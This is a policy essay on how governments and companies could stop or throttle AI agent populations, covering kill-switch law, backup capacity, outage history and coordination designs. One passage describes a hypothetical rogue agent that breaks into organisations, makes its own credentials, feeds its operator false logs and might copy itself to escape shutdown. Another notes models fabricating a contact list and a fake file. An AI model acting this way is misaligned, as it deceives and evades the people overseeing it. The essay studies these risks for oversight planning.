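CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* raises another objection, arguing that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s US plan to build government access into encrypted telephones, and critics feared that others would find a way to use that access. The comparison goes too far, because the bill would not give the government direct control of a kill switch. Officials would send an order to the company, whose staff would carry it out with controls that most providers already have. But if hospitals and utilities come to depend on one model,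 an intruder who got hold of those controls could do a lot of damage by stopping it, so the company would need to guard them as carefully as the model itself.

### When there is nobody useful to order

All these powers depend on a company being able to stop the agents when told to. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which it can't. A developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates new credentials for itself, and sends the firm false logs so that nothing looks wrong.

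The AI Kill Switch Act would be of little use here. The firm running the agent probably earns less than $500 million from it, so the Secretary couldn't order the firm to do anything. The developer may be large enough, but it has no way to shut down this copy.

Officials could then turn to the data-centre operator, the networks that connect it to the internet, and finally the electricity supply. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the companies refused to help, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time. Cutting the grid connection might not work anyway, because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent cases when they lost grid power. Officials would also have to find the right building, and an agent that could copy itself elsewhere might do so before the order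 arrived.

Grid operators can disconnect whole neighbourhoods when they have to, but this authority exists to keep the grid in balance. Nobody could use it to disconnect a computer just because it is dangerous, since a data centre running a rogue agent may be drawing exactly as much power as it should.

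## Who would do the agents' work while they were off?

An official with the legal power to stop a model, and good evidence that its agents are causing harm, still has to consider the work those agents would have done. Grid operators keep enough reserve capacity to replace their biggest power station. If there is little reserve to replace agents, an authority can slow them only a little before the slowdown itself does damage, and fear of that damage will probably make the authority wait too long to act.

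### A million tasks a day

In a hypothetical country, agents do 1,000,000 tasks a day, 700,000 of them on one model. Other providers' models do the remaining 300,000 and could handle 60,000 more. People could do another 20,000. If the main model stops, 80,000 of its tasks would be covered and 620,000 would go undone each day.

Throttling the model by up to 11.4% (80,000 ÷ 700,000) leaves nothing undone. Past that point, every further task the authority holds back is a task nobody does:

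| Cut to the model's work | Tasks displaced each day | Tasks left undone each day |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 80,000 | 0 |
| 25% | 175,000 | 95,000 |
| 50% | 350,000 | 270,000 |
| 100% | 700,000 | 620,000 |

After three days off, the backlog is 1,860,000 tasks. The model then returns to its usual 700,000 a day, so clearing the backlog with the spare capacity of 80,000 a day takes about 23 days. If the model has to stop again during that time, the reserves are already busy.

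Some of the example's assumptions make a stop look worse than it would be. One is that every undone task still needs doing, but some tasks, such as booking a lunch, are no longer needed once the day has passed. If half the tasks lapse, the backlog clears in under 12 days. Another is that the model has no spare capacity when it returns. If it could run 10% above normal, even the full backlog would clear in about 12 days.

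Other assumptions are too optimistic, namely that any reserve can do any task, that the reserves start the moment the model stops, and that staff keep up the extra work for nearly four weeks.

If the authority copied the grid's rule, it would need 700,000 tasks of reserve, more than twice what the other providers do in total. Nobody is likely to pay for that. A smaller target would cover only the work that can't wait. If that is a tenth of what the model does, or 70,000 tasks, the existing 80,000 would be enough, but only if somebody had sorted the urgent tasks from the rest beforehand.

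### What could take over, and how soon

The times here are rough estimates, except that OpenAI did take about 24 hours to return ChatGPT's users to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

| Reserve | How soon it could start | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the model | Minutes if it is still on sale, up to a day or so if not | It may have the same fault |
| A second provider | Seconds if the deployer has tested it, weeks if there is no contract | Its spare capacity |
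| Spare computing capacity | Minutes to hours if the chips are idle, months if someone has to buy them | It needs a suitable model to run |
| Human staff | Hours if they still do similar work, months if the firm has to recruit | Numbers and practice |
| Waiting | At once | Deadlines, and the backlog afterwards |

The example leaves out the model's earlier version, which may be the best reserve. When a provider stops a model because it behaves badly, the chips that ran it could run its predecessor instead, and most of the 700,000 tasks might then continue. When Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos in June 2026, its older models stayed available.

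An earlier version is less useful when the infrastructure fails, because an older model running on the same infrastructure could easily go down too. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined Microsoft's services, found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in the services that ran language models.

A second provider protects against that, but models are not interchangeable. In *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, Tauschek (2026) advises companies to test a backup on their real prompts and tools before they need it, and to keep its contract and login details active. He also points out that one failed request from an agent can represent minutes of work and several half-finished changes. If the furniture maker's agent has already placed a timber order when its model stops, the replacement needs a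 record of the order, or it may order the timber again.

A different model may make the same mistake. If the supplier's notice is confusing enough, agents running on the second provider's model could cancel their orders too.

### Stops that nobody planned

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had outages within the same few hours. Walker (2026) called this unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. Claude's outage lasted almost three hours and interrupted agents as well as chats, because it affected the API and coding agent. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool followed at 14:43. OpenAI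 fixed a routing error after 34 minutes, then recorded a second period of errors.

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down for thousands of users right now* reported that two alternatives, Google's Gemini and Claude's small Haiku model, seemed unaffected by the outage. Outside monitoring later showed that Gemini also had more failures than usual for about half an hour.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to partners who use it. Tauschek suggests that traffic from the failing services may have strained the others. The stated causes make this less likely, since a data-centre outage or a routing error can happen without extra traffic.

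Even if the overlap was a coincidence, it was a fairly rare one. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over 90 days and Anthropic reported 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If the two fail independently, they should be down together for about three minutes every 90 days on average, so a 34-minute overlap would happen about once every three years. One such event can't establish a hidden link, and outages may cluster in working hours anyway. But a deployer who multiplies the two failure rates to estimate the risk of losing both providers is assuming that they share nothing important.

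Services run by different companies sometimes fail together. In June 2025, a faulty update took down many Google Cloud services for about three hours. Cloudflare lost several services too, including one that runs AI models, because it relied on outside storage that failed in the same incident.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 shows why a service can stay down long after engineers fix the original fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence, in Pacific time:

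1. At 11:48 pm on 19 October, an automated system deleted the internet addresses of a widely used database service in Northern Virginia. Engineers restored them by 2:25 am.
2. The system that manages AWS's physical servers then tried to re-establish contact with all of them. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no set procedure for it, and from 4:14 am they got out of it by limiting new work and restarting machines.
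3. A backlog of network updates made healthy machines appear faulty, so an automatic failover system took some of them out of service. Engineers switched that system off at 9:36 am.
4. AWS had restored most services by 2:20 pm, about 12 hours after it fixed the original fault.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that Signal stopped working and Slack and Zoom had problems. Customers who kept copies of their database in other regions could keep using them, though the copies fell out of sync with the one in Virginia. During the recovery, AWS delayed background jobs to keep capacity for requests that needed a quick answer.

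Anyone restarting an agent population could face the same problem as the engineers in step 2. If 1,860,000 waiting tasks all start when the model returns, they may overwhelm it. The provider would do better to start the tasks gradually, with the urgent ones first.

### When everyone names the same backup

In early March 2026, many people were calling for a boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal with the US Defense Department. As new users arrived at Claude, its apps went down for part of a morning, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*. Anthropic said it had faced a week of unprecedented demand, but did not directly attribute the outage to the new users. Carrier Management (2026) reported that companies that had built Claude into their own systems were unaffected. tbreak (2026) reported that traffic then rose at ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and that programmers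 turned to other coding assistants and to models on their own computers.

Those users had spread their move over several days. Agents could switch within seconds if their owners had set up automatic failover.

In the example, the other providers can complete at most 360,000 tasks a day. If all 700,000 displaced tasks arrive on top of the usual 300,000, and the providers accept requests at random, only 36% of tasks are completed. The providers' existing customers then lose 192,000 tasks a day, even though nothing was wrong with the models they had chosen. If software retries each failed task up to three times, the load rises to about 3.4 million requests a day, but the providers still complete only 360,000 tasks.

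The usable reserve also shrinks if every deployer names the same backup provider. Suppose the spare capacity for 60,000 tasks is split equally among three providers. The shared backup could then take on only 20,000 tasks. Adding the 20,000 that people can do gives a reserve of 40,000, and the largest harmless throttle falls from 11.4% to 5.7%.

This can happen even if every deployer is careful. The furniture maker picks the second-best model as its backup, and so do thousands of other firms, none of which can see what the others have picked. Providers can protect their existing customers by serving them first, and a random delay before switching would soften the initial surge but wouldn't add capacity. Somebody would have to compare the deployers' plans and spread them across the three providers to use all the spare capacity of 60,000 tasks.

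### Do people keep the skill?

People may lose practice at work that AI does for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

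The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the season or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per examination hardly changed.

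A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using it. If so, staff would perform worst on the first day of a stop, having relied on agents until the day before.

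The comparison with agents is loose, because all these doctors kept examining patients themselves. At the furniture maker, a buyer whose agent places every order may not have placed one for a year, or may have left the company. But lost skill is not the main limit in the example, because people can cover less than 3% of the model's work even at full skill. If the 20,000 tasks they can do fell by 21%, as the Polish detection rate did, the largest harmless throttle would drop only from 11.4% to 10.8%.

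### Who has to hold reserves today?

Financial firms come closest to having such a duty. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required all but the smallest firms to keep enough redundant computing capacity for their business needs. If a technology supplier supports a critical function, the firm must also have an exit plan that identifies alternatives. As a last resort, regulators can make firms suspend their use of a critical supplier's service, and the firms would then need those plans.

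The act does not specifically require a second AI model, and a bank could probably plan to return to manual work instead. Firms must give regulators a register of their technology contracts, which could show that hundreds of banks depend on one model provider. The register would be less useful for finding a shared backup, because it need not include a provider that a bank has named in a plan but has no contract with.

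British rules require banks to set a limit on how long each important service can be disrupted. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. A bank that can tolerate two days without an agent may be able to wait for it to return instead of keeping a reserve. A separate regime for critical suppliers covers the resilience of their own services but does not require them to keep capacity free for a rival's customers.

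These rules don't cover the furniture maker. Its contract may entitle it to credits after an outage, but those don't replace the agent. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider moving work to a backup, but it wouldn't require anyone to have one ready. Electricity customers pay for the grid's idle reserves through their bills. An AI provider that kept chips idle for other companies' emergencies would bear the cost alone, unless deployers paid for the capacity in advance or a regulator required it.

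## Should one body coordinate the rest?

Model providers, cloud companies, platforms and governments can each stop some AI agents, but nobody can make them all act together. American electricity companies were in much the same position until 2007, when common rules for them became enforceable. That change took two large blackouts and more than 41 years from the first one.

### How the grid got its authority

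In November 1965, a blackout left 30 million people in eight north-eastern states and Ontario without power, some of them for 13 hours. The industry set up a reliability council 31 months later, according to Power Magazine's *Mandatory reliability rules are coming are you ready to comply*. The council, later NERC, wrote criteria for running the grid but couldn't enforce them. It relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to First and Faugust's *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025).

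As electricity companies began to compete, a NERC-appointed panel recommended mandatory standards in December 1997. The panel based its plan largely on finance, where the SEC lets industry bodies police their own members under its supervision. NERC's board approved a draft law in February 1999, and several bills in Congress included it, but none passed.

On 14 August 2003, more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada lost power, at a cost of about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies had contributed directly to the blackout by breaking NERC's voluntary standards. Congress made standards mandatory in August 2005, using NERC's draft almost word for word.

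FERC approved the first 83 standards in March 2007, and they became enforceable that June, with daily fines for violations. NERC's president said that voluntary guidelines had worked "very well to a point" (ElectricNet, 2007).

### Will agents follow the same path?

Some of the same conditions exist for AI. One company's agents can harm people who have no contract with it, safety commitments are often voluntary, and competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it alone is careful. Parts of the industry are already asking for a supervised body of their own. Google proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" modeled partly on NERC, according to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*. Its other model is FINRA, which polices US brokers under the SEC. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, reports that Treasury Secretary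 Scott Bessent and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also want a FINRA for AI.

NERC sets rules for the grid but leaves the balancing to others. Google's proposal concerns the safety of frontier models, so it would give AI a counterpart to NERC but leave nobody watching agents in real time.

American utilities were also balancing their own areas long before the law required it, so the 2005 act mostly made existing practice compulsory. No such practice exists yet for agent populations, and model providers have less self-interest in starting one. A utility that ignored the council's criteria risked blacking out its own customers, whereas a model provider loses little if its customers' agents buy up a timber supplier's entire stock.

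One industry's history isn't enough to tell how often or how quickly disasters lead to new authorities. After the flash crash of May 2010, the SEC approved new trading halts within weeks because it already had the power. After the 2003 blackout, Congress had to pass a law first, which took two years. It might have taken longer if NERC hadn't finished its draft of the law four years before the blackout. Anyone who expects an accident to force action on AI agents has a good reason to work out the details beforehand.

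In CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, Christopher Covino recommends the NERC model for AI developers but expects valid concerns about self-policing, lax standards and regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Covino proposes addressing these concerns with strong government oversight and a role for civil society.

### Finding the right switch

Feldgoise and colleagues sort possible kill switches into levels, from chips and power supplies to software and communications networks. Each level has one or more owners, who have technical control of the switch and can carry out an order. The owner might not be the company that developed the AI. Each level offers both narrow and broad actions. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many.

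The right choice depends on the incident. If a customer is misusing a commercial model, the provider can restrict that customer's access. If an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, several owners may have to act at once. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest questions for matching an incident to an action:

1. Where is the incident coming from?
2. What is the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will stop it?
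3. Who controls that action, and how can officials reach them?
4. How will anyone check that it worked?

In the case of the 5,000 purchasing agents, a badly worded notice about late deliveries causes the trouble. The least disruptive action is for the first timber supplier to correct the notice, which doesn't involve a kill switch. The second supplier could then check the result by watching its orders fall. Officials who started from a list of kill switches would probably have throttled a model instead.

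No one currently has the job of asking these questions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks for AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or make it stoppable, and none fully explains how to coordinate an interruption or when the system may restart.

### When nobody governs all the agents

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, divide deployments into three tiers. The tier depends on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share:

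| Tier | Who sets the rules | What can restrain agents that act in unison |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which runs every agent | It can log, cap, pause or shut down all of them |
| Federated governance | Several organisations that accept a common framework, such as a marketplace's terms | The marketplace can monitor the whole population, delay transactions and trigger limits |
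| Open environments | Nobody | Each organisation can restrict its own agents, and anything more is voluntary |

Reid and colleagues describe how agents could destabilise a market with only a few sellers, such as insurance. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and most customers' agents switch to it at once. If the insurer responds by raising its price, the agents all move to the next cheapest insurer, which then raises its price too. A marketplace that hosted all the insurers could slow the cycle by imposing a delay between an agent's decision and the transaction.

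In an open environment, agents interact without a marketplace between them. A firm can still treat strangers' agents as untrustworthy, give its own agent few tools and limit how often it acts. These measures protect the firm but, like any limit on a single agent, do little about a surge across many agents.

The purchasing agents belong partly to each of the last two tiers. A supplier's terms can bind them while they are on its website, but no common rules apply to them across suppliers.

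Using different models doesn't reliably prevent agents from making the same mistake. In an experiment called AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file that appeared to contain it. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The group included models from different companies, but they shared a file system, so the mistake spread.

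For halts that span several platforms, Reid and colleagues find that operators lack a forum where they can agree to act together and legal protection for interrupting other people's business. A coordinating body could provide the forum without controlling any switches, and a short law could provide the protection.

It is less clear how soon anyone will need this. Companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and often limited agents that dealt with outsiders to narrow tasks. They consulted only a selection of firms, so their findings don't show how common wider use is. Reid and colleagues argue for building shared monitoring early, because it may be very hard to add once large agent populations are operating.

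### Four designs for one false report

Suppose a false report comes out at 9:00 one morning that a large building-materials wholesaler has gone bankrupt. The wholesaler has orders from 60,000 firms that use purchasing agents. Provider A runs 30,000 of the agents, Provider B runs 20,000 and Provider C runs 10,000. One cloud company hosts A and C, and another hosts B. All the firms use the same payment network.

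Every minute, 3,000 agents read the report, cancel their firms' orders and pay deposits to the same rival. The rival has stock for 15,000 extra orders and runs out at 9:05, but keeps accepting deposits. If nobody intervenes, all 60,000 firms have cancelled by the time the wholesaler's denial reaches everyone at 9:20, and 45,000 of them have no materials on the way.

**One public authority** receives live counts from the providers and the payment network and can order any of them to act. Its staff see the surge within a minute. If they need ten minutes to confirm that something is wrong, and the providers need two more to carry out the order, cancellations stop at 9:13, after 39,000 firms have cancelled.

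**Each provider balances its own area** under a coordinator that adds up their counts. When the total jumps, the coordinator asks all three providers for the cause. They can search their own records, so they find the false report in five minutes. A minute later they block cancellations that rely on it, and cancellations stop at 9:07.

**Separate sector authorities** each watch one industry. The payments authority sees the rival's deposits rise from 20 a minute to 3,000 and has the payment network hold new deposits from 9:05. That protects the firms' money, but no authority covers wholesalers' order books, so the cancellations continue.

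Automatic local limits need no central controller. Each wholesaler's website caps cancellations at ten times the normal rate. This wholesaler normally gets ten a minute, so it accepts 100 a minute, or 2,000 by 9:20. The rival can supply all the firms whose cancellations are accepted.

| Design | Who sees the pattern | Who acts | When cancellations stop | Firms left without materials | What can fail |
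|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Nobody | Nobody | 9:20 | 45,000 | |
| One public authority | Its staff | Providers, on its orders | 9:13 | 24,000 | Officials have to work out the cause from outside |
| Providers under a coordinator | The coordinator, with the providers' help | Each provider | 9:07 | 6,000 | A provider can refuse |
| Separate sector authorities | The payments authority | The payment network | 9:20 | 45,000 | The harm falls outside its sector |
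| Automatic local limits | Nobody has to | Each website | Limited from 9:00 | None | The surge may be spread too thinly to trigger them |

The response times are guesses, and they favour the coordinator over the public authority. An authority that asked the providers the same question could be just as fast, and it would have an advantage if one of them refused to help. If Provider C ignored the coordinator, its agents would cancel another 6,500 orders between 9:07 and 9:20, leaving 12,500 firms without materials instead of 6,000. The authority could order C to comply, or order the cloud company to suspend C's account, which would also cut off C's other customers.

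Local limits work best here because every cancellation reaches the same website. If the false report had been about 500 small wholesalers instead, each would get seven cancellations a minute rather than the usual one. That is still below the cap of ten, so no limit would take effect and all 60,000 firms would cancel. A coordinator would still see total cancellations rise from 500 a minute to 3,500.

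A limit can also do harm when agents are right. If the large wholesaler really had gone bankrupt, its customers would have needed to leave quickly, but at 100 cancellations a minute the last of them would have waited ten hours. Somebody therefore needs the power to lift a limit as well as impose one.

The designs can be combined. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes tiered circuit breakers that start with higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents and end with a pause on all non-essential agent activity. Each halt would trigger an investigation to classify the problem and, if necessary, contain it before normal activity resumed. The proposal assumes that the agents trade inside a controlled market, where an operator can reach all of them. On the open web, local limits could serve as the early steps, but a general pause would need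 something like the coordinator or the public authority.

Local limits are also the easiest to start with, because a website can benefit from one even if no other site has one. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that tools for overseeing an agent or undoing its actions are useful even if few companies adopt them. But a coordinator that gets data from only one of three providers would miss much of a surge.

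If several organisations could raise the alarm, one of them should probably have a duty to do so. Perez describes how a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. For more than 20 minutes, no passer-by pressed the marked stop button. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Research Perez cites found that somebody steps in during about nine in ten public conflicts, so bystanders usually help. But agents flooding a supplier are much harder to notice than a trapped man, and each company that sees part of the surge could reasonably assume another is dealing with it.

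### The dangers of a central switch

In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI argues for central control. It says that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people, and that governments have no infrastructure for stopping several companies at once. A staffed emergency line between companies would greatly reduce the delay, while a switch that stops several companies goes much further and creates new risks.

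An intruder who gained control of the switch could stop the agents of 60,000 firms with one forged order. Perez reports that an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. Trained staff would be harder to fool, but a central body would also attract more skilled attackers. The body could limit the damage by having a second organisation confirm each order and by making orders expire after 15 minutes unless renewed. If it could only pass on warnings, a forged message would mostly waste the providers' time.

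Governments could also misuse the switch. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, responded to researchers' proposal to build shut-off controls into AI chips by warning that users at home and abroad would worry about the US government unilaterally shutting down their computing. In June 2026, the government forced two Anthropic models offline without any such switch, in what Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls the first use of export controls against a live AI model. The danger therefore exists even without a central body. Clear thresholds and court review would make abuse harder, but only if the law also stopped officials from using older powers to avoid them.

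The coordinator in the example needs only the providers' running counts, which for 20 kinds of activity come to 60 numbers a minute and include no names. This avoids a central store of prompts, which would be valuable to spies and which the police might be tempted to use. When a total looks wrong, the providers search their own records and report only the cause. A count could still reveal something private if very few people were doing that activity, so providers would have to merge small groups.

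National borders are harder to deal with. If Provider B were abroad, an order that bound only A and C would leave a third of the agents running. The grid offers a partial answer. Under the 2005 act, one standards body was meant to cover North America. FERC oversees its work in the United States, while Canada and Mexico decide for themselves whether to recognise it. But power lines cross the borders, so neighbouring countries have a strong interest in one another's reliability.

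Trust between allies over AI has been declining. The US order of June 2026 cut off institutions in allied countries too, as Lawfare notes. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud and AI services into four levels and reserve the highest for services free from interference by non-EU countries. European governments are unlikely to let an American body switch off their companies' agents, but they might well accept warnings from one.

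Sharing reports but not control therefore avoids much of the danger, though it can't make Provider C cooperate. National authorities could keep a narrow power to order providers to cooperate. Perez similarly proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop agents wherever they can be halted, and an emergency power over the infrastructure they run on.

For AI agents, however, the main gap may be technical capacity rather than legal power. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 incidents, the system could have been stopped, but the means were missing. The gap was legal authority in 506 of these, but for agentic systems it was usually technical capacity. The agentic cases were only about a tenth of the total and often involved physical harm, so they are weak evidence about purchasing software.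 Still, a new authority would achieve little if nobody had built the controls it needed.

### Are deployers already answerable?

A simpler view is that no new body is needed, because every agent acts for someone. If the furniture maker's agent places a bad order, the furniture maker can pay for it and give the agent tighter instructions. Similarly, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England told MPs that a bank would probably be liable for its agent. Holding deployers liable works well when one agent causes an identifiable loss, and it gives deployers a reason to prevent further losses.

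It works much less well when the harm comes from thousands of small acts. Suppose the cancellations cost the wholesaler in the example $90 million. Each firm's share is $1,500, which is hardly worth a lawsuit, and each had a right to cancel. If any one firm had kept its order, the wholesaler would have lost almost as much. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, in which many reasonable actions combine to cause harm and none is decisive. Better records would identify all 60,000 firms but wouldn't make any one of them responsible for the whole loss.

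The wholesaler could sue whoever published the false report, if it could find them and they could pay $90 million. The rumoured timber shortage might have no culprit, because a rumour can grow out of honest guesses.

Liability also gives deployers little reason to hold back when materials are scarce. A firm whose agent waits to check a rumour may find that less careful firms have bought everything. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or another renewable resource. Given neutral instructions, the models usually used it up quickly, even though they could have used it sustainably. Research shows that human communities can preserve such resources with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations. No single deployer can impose these measures on its competitors.
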